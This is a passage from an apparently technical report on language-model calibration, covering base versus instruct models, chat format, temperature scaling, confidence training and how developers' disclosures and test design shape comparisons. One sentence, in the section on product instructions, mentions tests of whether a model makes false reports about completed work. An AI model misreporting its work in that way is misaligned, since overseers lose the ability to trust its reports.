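| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, post-training added 0.131 to ECE and the chat format added another 0.027, so the format accounts for about a sixth of the gap between base and instruct models. Its share ranges from around half in the two Llama models to almost nothing in Qwen3 4B.

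The table is also evidence that families diverge mainly during post-training. The base models' ECEs lie between 0.04 and 0.10, while the instruct models' range from 0.11 to 0.42 in the chat format. Post-training worsened calibration much less in the Llama models than in the Gemma models, although the experiment can't show which part of each developer's recipe was responsible.

The chat format has a larger effect when researchers ask a model to judge an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the assistant's reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. All six instruct models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it used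 a verbal label such as "somewhat high". With verbal labels, the difference ranged from under 3 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 for Qwen3 30B.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Such a bias might also help explain Claude Sonnet 4's extreme overconfidence on HaluEval, where the prompt presented ready-made answers as the model's own.

This is the opposite of sycophancy, which would make a model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. The wording may also contribute, since one of the prompts uses "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

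Users can reduce the bias without retraining by presenting the model's answer as if they had written it. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by 0.10 for the probability of "true", 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for verbal labels. The paper's other chat results may have used the ordinary format, in which the answer is the assistant's. If so, the change would close about half of the gap to base models for the probability of "true", more than four fifths for percentages and all of it for verbal labels.

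These figures probably overstate the benefit. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence would reduce ECE. In ordinary use, a model that is usually right could become underconfident. The method also helped on open-ended questions, but by less. On an open-ended version of MMLU, ECE fell by 0.06, 0.15 and 0.18.

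The base models were also poorly calibrated when asked to state their confidence as a percentage. Their average ECE was 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the instruct models in the chat format. Good calibration in a base model's token probabilities doesn't carry over to the confidence it states.

### Reversing the change with a temperature

Post-training could harm calibration by destroying a model's information about which answers are doubtful, or by keeping that information but distorting the confidence levels it assigns to them. The second problem is much easier to repair.

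The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With two possible answers and *T* = 2.5, a confidence of 97% becomes 80%. Kadavath and colleagues applied this same temperature to an RLHF model in 2022, and it largely repaired the model's calibration on three different tests.

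A simple case shows why one number can be enough. At its optimum, RLHF multiplies each answer's earlier probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, with *β* again the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the reward *r* rises with the logarithm of the earlier probability, so that $r = a\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for some positive number *a*. Then

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(a/\beta)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+a/\beta}$$

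RLHF has raised every probability to the power 1 + *a*/*β*, and a temperature of *T* = 1 + *a*/*β* reverses this exactly. A temperature of 2.5 would correspond to *a* = 1.5*β*.

Real rewards won't follow this formula exactly, but they may come close. In a calibrated base model, more probable answers are right more often. If people prefer right answers, the reward for an answer will on average rise with the probability the base model gives it.

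Suppose there are two possible answers, each one's reward equals its chance of being right, and *β* is one third. RLHF then turns a calibrated confidence of 60% into 73%, and 90% into 99%. A temperature of 2.5 corrects most of the distortion, bringing these back to 60% and 86%. It overcorrects at high confidence, so an answer that started at 99% ends at 95%.

Some independent evidence supports this account. Kadavath and colleagues mention that, on a test of gender bias, earlier RLHF models from Anthropic scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. We would expect this if RLHF had mainly sharpened the base model's probabilities.

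### Where a temperature fails

Temperature scaling can't undo a change in how the model ranks answers. Suppose a calibrated model gives 60% to answer A and 40% to answer B, but B gets 0.2 more reward for its style. With *β* = 0.1, training raises B to 83%, although B is right only 40% of the time. No temperature can bring B below 50%, because scaling never changes which answer is most likely.

A single temperature also fails when training has sharpened a model's predictions by different amounts on different tasks. Jin and colleagues tested this on their four badly calibrated preference-trained models, using a mix of multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other sets. They fitted the temperature either on Alpaca's general instructions or on questions from the same mix. The figures are ECEs.

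| Model | Original | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Fitting a single temperature on similar questions brought all four models to an ECE below 0.06, so their letter probabilities still contained much of the information needed for calibration. But the temperature fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for two of the models. Alpaca is a hard test of transfer because it differs from multiple-choice questions in both format and subject, which may be why Kadavath and colleagues had more success using one temperature for three tests. They had also warned that heavier reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could fix.

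Jin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training the models themselves to give less concentrated probabilities. After training on Alpaca, the four models had ECEs between 0.04 and 0.11 on the multiple-choice test. Mistral's calibration improved the most, but its accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

Temperature scaling is also poorly suited to models that reason before they answer because, as Yaldiz and colleagues found, the final token mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning. Lowering that token's probability could match average confidence to average accuracy, but it would not help identify which conclusions are wrong. Raising the temperature while the model writes is different because it affects every token of the reasoning and can change the answer too.

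The Qwen3 experiment suggests that post-trained models have a distorted confidence scale and also lack some skill at judging their own answers. On TriviaQA, the original model's confidence ranked its answers fairly well (AUROC 0.829) but was poorly calibrated (ECE 0.255), with nearly all scores at the two ends of the scale.

*Know When You're Wrong* shows how such extreme confidence affects a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to choose how cautious the system should be.

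SFT also raised the AUROC on TriviaQA to 0.908. Temperature scaling couldn't have done this, because with only two options, "Yes" and "No", it changes the confidence values but not their order, so AUROC stays the same. The improvement must come from something the model learned about its answers.

### What models learn about their own accuracy

Training a model to predict whether it will answer correctly could improve calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't, but the results so far depend on how similar new questions are to the training data. Kadavath and colleagues used only TriviaQA questions to train a 52-billion-parameter model to estimate, before answering, the probability that it knew the answer. Its estimates were very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, where they were mostly too low.

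The estimates still ranked arithmetic questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training cut the Brier score on arithmetic from 0.194 to 0.042, so the problem was largely the scale of the estimates. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, even the ranking was poor, with an AUROC of 0.606, and the model gave low estimates for almost every question.

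In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) examined more closely what such training teaches. They had ten small open models, including base and post-trained versions, answer multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. They defined a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the right option. They then trained a LoRA add-on and a simple readout of the model's internal activations to predict that probability before the model answered.

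On topics left out of the training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the predictions were also read from the models' activations rather than stated by the models. But the training clearly produced a useful signal for every model and question set.

That signal often measured something other than accuracy. Yax and colleagues compared it with the consistency of a model's answers, which they calculated from the probabilities of the *M* options:

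$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln M}$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always chooses the same one. A model that reliably chooses the same wrong option has high consistency but low accuracy. For example, if it gives 90% probability to one wrong option and splits the rest evenly among the other three, its consistency is 0.69 and its accuracy is about 3%.

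On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5 9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model kept choosing the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even though the model did worse than that on many questions.

On arithmetic the result was reversed, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. The arithmetic test was much closer to its training data than the medical test was to its own. The test problems were easy multiplications, and the training had included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions. Models trained on arithmetic went back to following consistency when tested on science or medicine.

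Across more than 38,000 test questions, the models' confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data. The models learned to match their confidence to consistency early in training. They learned to match it to accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training data. A model seems to learn both how firmly it holds an answer, which it can judge for any question, and how well it tends to do on particular kinds of questions, which doesn't carry over to other kinds.

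A developer who has questions like those users ask could train a model to recognize where it tends to fail, including some errors it makes consistently. On unfamiliar questions, the same training would mainly help the model report when it is undecided between answers, which can also be useful.

The study covers small models that recall facts without reasoning. A larger model that can check its work might catch more of its consistent errors, so the result may not hold more widely. If it does, preference collapse would be harder to repair than a distorted scale. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is highly consistent, so confidence training on other topics would probably teach it to report high confidence in that answer.

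## What comparisons of closed models can and cannot show

Experiments on open models show that the reward, the fine-tuning data and the prompt format can change a model's calibration. They do not establish whether the same causes explain the differences among Claude, GPT and Gemini.

Some findings from open models also hold for closed ones. GPT-5.2 was overconfident in its own answers, as six open models were, and GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed far more often than they were right. A reward that gives nothing for abstaining also favors guessing in a model of any size. But in the open models, the size of an effect, and sometimes its direction, depended on training details such as the strength of the KL penalty or the number of passes through a dataset. To explain why two commercial families differ in calibration, we would need to know these details for both, and developers publish very little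 about them.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes post-training in one sentence, which gives its aim (an assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution) but no methods. A note on paid workers lists preference selection among their tasks, so human comparisons evidently still play some part. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination, but nothing in its description of training would explain the improvement. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of the larger Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

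OpenAI comes a little closer to naming a cause. The training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes only the use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. But the safety overview credits Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. New grading could well reduce guessing, but the overview doesn't describe the change. The section on hallucinations counts factual errors but doesn't measure confidence or mention training.

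Google DeepMind's model cards often refer readers to earlier cards. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) refers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for architecture and training data, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for known limitations. Both cards mention hallucinations only as a general limitation of such models. The most informative card, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human preference data, and mentions reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback".

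Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers model training in about one page, within a chapter on safety measures. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page, with entries up to 5 November 2026, lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon but none for Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads AA-Omniscience.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asks developers for such details and scores their answers in its Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index's first 20 points concern training data, and Google earned 5 of them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which covers Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google lost one of the other 15 because it didn't publish the instructions it gives to the people who produce training data. Testing whether annotators teach models to sound sure would require those instructions, because they might cover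 how to treat hedging.

The three developers describe similar post-training. Google names instruction data, reinforcement learning and human preferences, OpenAI names reinforcement learning, and Anthropic names preference selection. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that one developer skips a kind of training that the others use. If post-training explains why calibration differs between the families, the cause is more likely to be the content of the rewards, the amount of training or the order of the stages, which the developers leave out.

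Open developers don't necessarily report calibration either. The nine reports in which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration scores include those for Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. The difference is that outsiders can download many open base models and measure the calibration themselves. For closed models, each of the four explanations depends on something that outsiders mostly can't observe:

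| Explanation | What a direct test needs | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining creates calibration and rewards break it | The base model's answers to the same questions | No |
| Preference rewards penalize doubt | The reward model's scores for hedged and plain answers | No |
| Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing | The training reward for a wrong answer and for abstaining | No |
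| Families have different answering thresholds | The model's answers under different announced penalties | Yes, but not how training set the threshold |

Repeated sampling can partly make up for the token probabilities that developers withhold, but only for the finished model.

### How the test itself can create a difference

ECE depends on accuracy, so a model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.70 on a test where it answers 30% of the questions correctly and 0.10 on a test where it answers 90% correctly.

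Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were nearly this certain in the tests by Ghosh and Panday, so most of the difference between their ECEs comes from a 10-point difference in accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower ECE because it stated lower confidence, although its accuracy was between those of the two Gemini models.

The choice of questions can favor one family. OpenAI collected SimpleQA's questions adversarially against GPT-4's answers, so the test should be hardest for models with the same knowledge gaps as GPT-4. A model from another developer, with different gaps, would look more accurate and therefore less overconfident.

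The same problem may affect OpenAI's evidence that Astra makes fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both on conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged an error. Suppose an older and a newer model each make errors in 10% of conversations, but mostly in different ones. If a developer keeps only the conversations where the older model failed and runs both models again, the older one might repeat its error 60% of the time while the newer one fails at its usual 10%. The newer model's error rate would look six times lower, although the two models are equally accurate overall. OpenAI warns that the error rates in its test are far higher than in ordinary use, but it doesn't specify which earlier models made the flagged errors. If Sol was one of them, the comparison favors Astra.

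The spread of question difficulty also matters. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a confidence estimate that reflects how hard each question is but ignores the model's answer. The chance of a right answer varied evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. The estimate had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, as good as many published results, even though it couldn't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

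When the chance of a right answer is spread evenly over a range of width *w* centered on 50%, such an estimate has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{w}{3}$$

If the questions were all of similar difficulty, each with a 40% to 60% chance of a correct answer, the same estimate would reach only 0.57. A test that mixes very easy and very hard questions makes any model with a rough sense of difficulty look good at judging its own answers. Models from different developers seem to share much of that sense, so such a test may show little about what is special to one family.

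The evidence on prompt wording is mixed. Xia and colleagues tried ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, nearly all of them open. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning and the model gave the same answer, most methods gave nearly the same confidence.

Wording that changes the task can change how models rank. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, announcing a one-point penalty for wrong answers reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The gaps under the ordinary prompt were small, but the one-sentence announcement clearly affected the models by different amounts, so a ranking by family applies only to the prompt used to produce it.

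Changing a model's reasoning effort can change its results even when its weights stay the same, as it did for GPT-5 mini, and tests don't always use the same effort for models from different developers. Artificial Analysis' late-2026 hallucination rates are for the Gemini 4 models at high effort, but for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Matching the labels wouldn't fully solve this, because "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at Google and OpenAI. Effort can also change the gap between models in the same family. OpenAI found that Astra's advantage over Sol in factual errors was especially large at very low reasoning settings.

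### Systems that contain more than one model

A commercial service may answer a question with a different model than the one the user chose. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with additional safeguards. In June 2026 those safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that checked each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry before Fable received it.

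DeepLearning.AI describes how this affected independent tests in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered prompts that the classifiers flagged. The API, which most testers used, returned a refusal instead. Testers could then either send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. Artificial Analysis included these "fallback" answers in its scores, and they accounted for roughly 8% of the tasks in its overall ranking.

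In some subjects the effect was far larger. On the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, the testing company Vals AI measured Fable 5's accuracy at 93.18% with fallback answers included and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. About 40% of the right answers behind the 93.18% figure therefore came from Opus 4.8. Nobody could measure Fable's calibration from the combined answers, because they come from two models that may be calibrated differently.

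A hypothetical case shows how much the scoring of refusals can matter. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions with 95% confidence and gets 57 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on those 60. A content rule blocks the other 40. The table shows three ways to score the blocked questions. The last assumes that the fallback model answers them with 95% confidence but only 75% accuracy.

| Treatment of the 40 blocked questions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
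|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 95% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Score as random guesses with 25% confidence | 67% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Use a second model's answers | 87% | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The main model behaves identically in all three rows. Its hallucination rate would change even more. If the test counts the blocked questions as abstentions, 3 of the 43 questions that weren't answered correctly have wrong answers, a rate of 7%. If it leaves the blocked questions out, only those 3 wrong answers remain, and the rate is 100%.

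This problem also affects published comparisons. Excluding the refusals that ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored as random guesses would lower GPT-5 Nano's Brier score from 0.133 to about 0.12. The lower figure isn't entirely fair either, since the questions the model refused may have been harder than the rest.

Instructions built into a product can also affect a model's honesty. OpenAI includes a standard developer prompt, a set of hidden instructions, in all its own products, partly to prevent models from misleading users. It left this prompt out when it tested whether Astra misleads users. Those tests cover false reports about completed work rather than confidence in facts, but they show that people who use ChatGPT and researchers who test a model without the prompt may see different behavior from the same weights. OpenAI also notes that its figures for earlier models may come from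 later versions than those it tested at launch, so two studies of "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not have tested the same model.

### Families that learn from each other

Comparing families is most useful if each developer's results are independent of the others'. Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, breaks that independence. If one developer's model acquires its overconfidence from another's this way, a researcher might conclude that two different training methods caused overconfidence, when only one did.

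Some open models combine training choices from two companies. The Alpaca answers that worsened LLaMA's calibration came from an OpenAI GPT model, so any confident style in them came from OpenAI rather than Meta. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-14B is an Alibaba base model that learned to reason from a DeepSeek model's outputs. If it is overconfident, its name alone doesn't show which company's choices are responsible.

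It is unclear how much of this happens in the commercial families. Anthropic lists synthetic data from "other models" among the training data for Sonnet 5 but doesn't specify which models. OpenAI also lists synthetic data in the summary of Astra's training content that it published under the EU AI Act. Google was more specific in its answers to Stanford CRFM, naming its own Gemini 1.5 and 2.X models as sources. That would pass habits from earlier Gemini models to later ones, making them resemble each other.

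Methods spread between developers too. Google told CRFM that it revises some of its fine-tuning answers with recipes "loosely inspired by Constitutional AI", which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. Comparing Claude with Gemini therefore does not cleanly isolate the effect of Constitutional AI.

There are also very few families, and they differ in many ways at once. Suppose researchers list ten features of training, rank three developers on each, and look for a feature whose ranking matches the developers' ranking for calibration. There are six possible rankings of three developers, so a feature with no effect matches by chance one time in six. If the features are unrelated, the probability that at least one of the ten matches is

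$$1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{10}\approx 0.84$$

Models from the same developer share data, staff and methods, so testing another one adds less information than testing a model from a new developer. With only three developers, researchers can almost always find a training choice that seems to explain the results.

### A tempting inference

In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 had a better Brier score than GPT-5 at its standard setting (0.103 against 0.117). These scores don't show that Claude is better calibrated because of Anthropic's version of RLHF, even though Anthropic wrote in its constitution that Claude should convey its confidence accurately.

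The difference is uncertain because it is only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs, and part of it may come from accuracy, discrimination or the scoring of copyright refusals rather than from calibration. In a small check, Claude Opus 4.7's repeated answers were also poorly calibrated.

Even if the difference is real, the proposed cause doesn't fit the other results well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191 on the same questions, although Anthropic had already been using a constitution for years. A method that both versions share can't explain why one did so much better, unless Anthropic changed how it applied the method. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from a developer with its own training methods, scored 0.103, the same as Opus 4.6.

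The conclusion could still be true. To support it, someone would have to show that the base models of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 were about equally calibrated, that Claude's calibration improved during preference training rather than another stage, and that the same base model was less well calibrated after training with a different preference method. Anthropic could check the first claim for its own model only, and could check the second in full. The third would require a new experiment.

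### What successive releases can identify

Comparing two releases from one developer removes some of these problems, especially when the later model builds on the earlier one. Google DeepMind names each Gemini model's starting point in its model card. It states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro builds on Gemini 3 Pro.

That narrows down what lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate, but it doesn't identify which change in post-training was responsible. Google could have added examples of abstention, penalized wrong answers, replaced a reward model or done all three, and any of these could have produced the same drop.

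A shared starting point also doesn't guarantee that two models have the same knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge ends in January 2025. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind gives a cutoff of March 2026 in some domains and January 2025 in others. Google evidently added newer information at some point in the Gemini 3 series, so a model that builds on another may have had more training that teaches facts, and it may abstain less because it knows more.

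The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell by 41 points, but OpenAI changed both the pretraining data and the grading in reinforcement learning. Either change, or something else, could have caused the fall, so this comparison can't even separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

The cleanest comparisons keep the weights fixed. Comparing one model at two levels of reasoning effort isolates the effect of effort. Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same Anthropic model with different safeguards, would isolate the effect of the safeguards. Outsiders couldn't make that comparison for the previous pair because Anthropic never released Mythos 5 to the public. Such comparisons can measure how the surrounding system affects confidence, but they provide no evidence about training.

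### Studies that would settle the matter

The simplest useful step would be for developers to measure calibration before and after every training stage, using the same questions and prompts. They should score stated confidence, repeated answers and abstention separately, because a stage can improve one signal and harm another. They should also report accuracy and AUROC, so that readers can tell better calibration from greater knowledge.

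Developers already test models partway through training for other purposes. Anthropic tested several snapshots from Sonnet 5's training for biological risks, along with a version without harmlessness safeguards. It published the highest score from any snapshot, which suits a test of dangerous abilities. For calibration, it would need to publish every snapshot's score. Google told CRFM that detailed information about its training data could help attackers poison that data, but a calibration score for each training stage would reveal almost no such information.

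Calibration scores from each training stage would show when calibration changed, but each stage involves many choices. To separate their effects, researchers need to train copies of one base model with recipes that differ in a single choice. Each explanation predicts a different result. Removing the reward model's bias against expressions of doubt should mainly lower stated confidence, while a stronger KL penalty should mainly make repeated answers to the same question vary more. A penalty for wrong answers should mainly increase abstention. If removing the reward model's bias didn't change stated confidence, that would be strong evidence against the preference explanation for that base model.

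The results might still depend on the base model. Let $E_{br}$ be the calibration error of a model with base *b* and post-training recipe *r*:

$$E_{br}=\mu+\alpha_b+\rho_r+\gamma_{br}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all combinations, $\alpha_b$ is the effect of the base, $\rho_r$ is the effect of the recipe, and $\gamma_{br}$ is any extra effect of that particular combination. As far as outsiders know, each commercial developer applies its recipe only to its own base models. Comparing three finished models therefore gives only three totals, each combining the effects of one base, one recipe and their combination. If the three errors are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, either the bases or the recipes could account for the whole difference.

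Training every base with every recipe would separate these effects. Three bases and three recipes make nine combinations. Repeating each run with a different random seed would show how much of the variation is chance. The combined effect $\gamma_{br}$ may well be large. Comparing base and instruct models, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training and the chat format together added 0.36 to the ECE of Gemma 3 4B but only 0.14 to that of Gemma 3 27B. If Google used similar recipes for both, the effect depends heavily on the base model.

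Academic groups could test every combination of base model and training recipe on open models with a few billion parameters. If each recipe had much the same effect on every base, the findings would more plausibly apply to closed models too. If the effects varied as much as they seem to between the two Gemma models, results from small open models would be a poor guide to closed ones, and only the developers could find out what their own recipes do.
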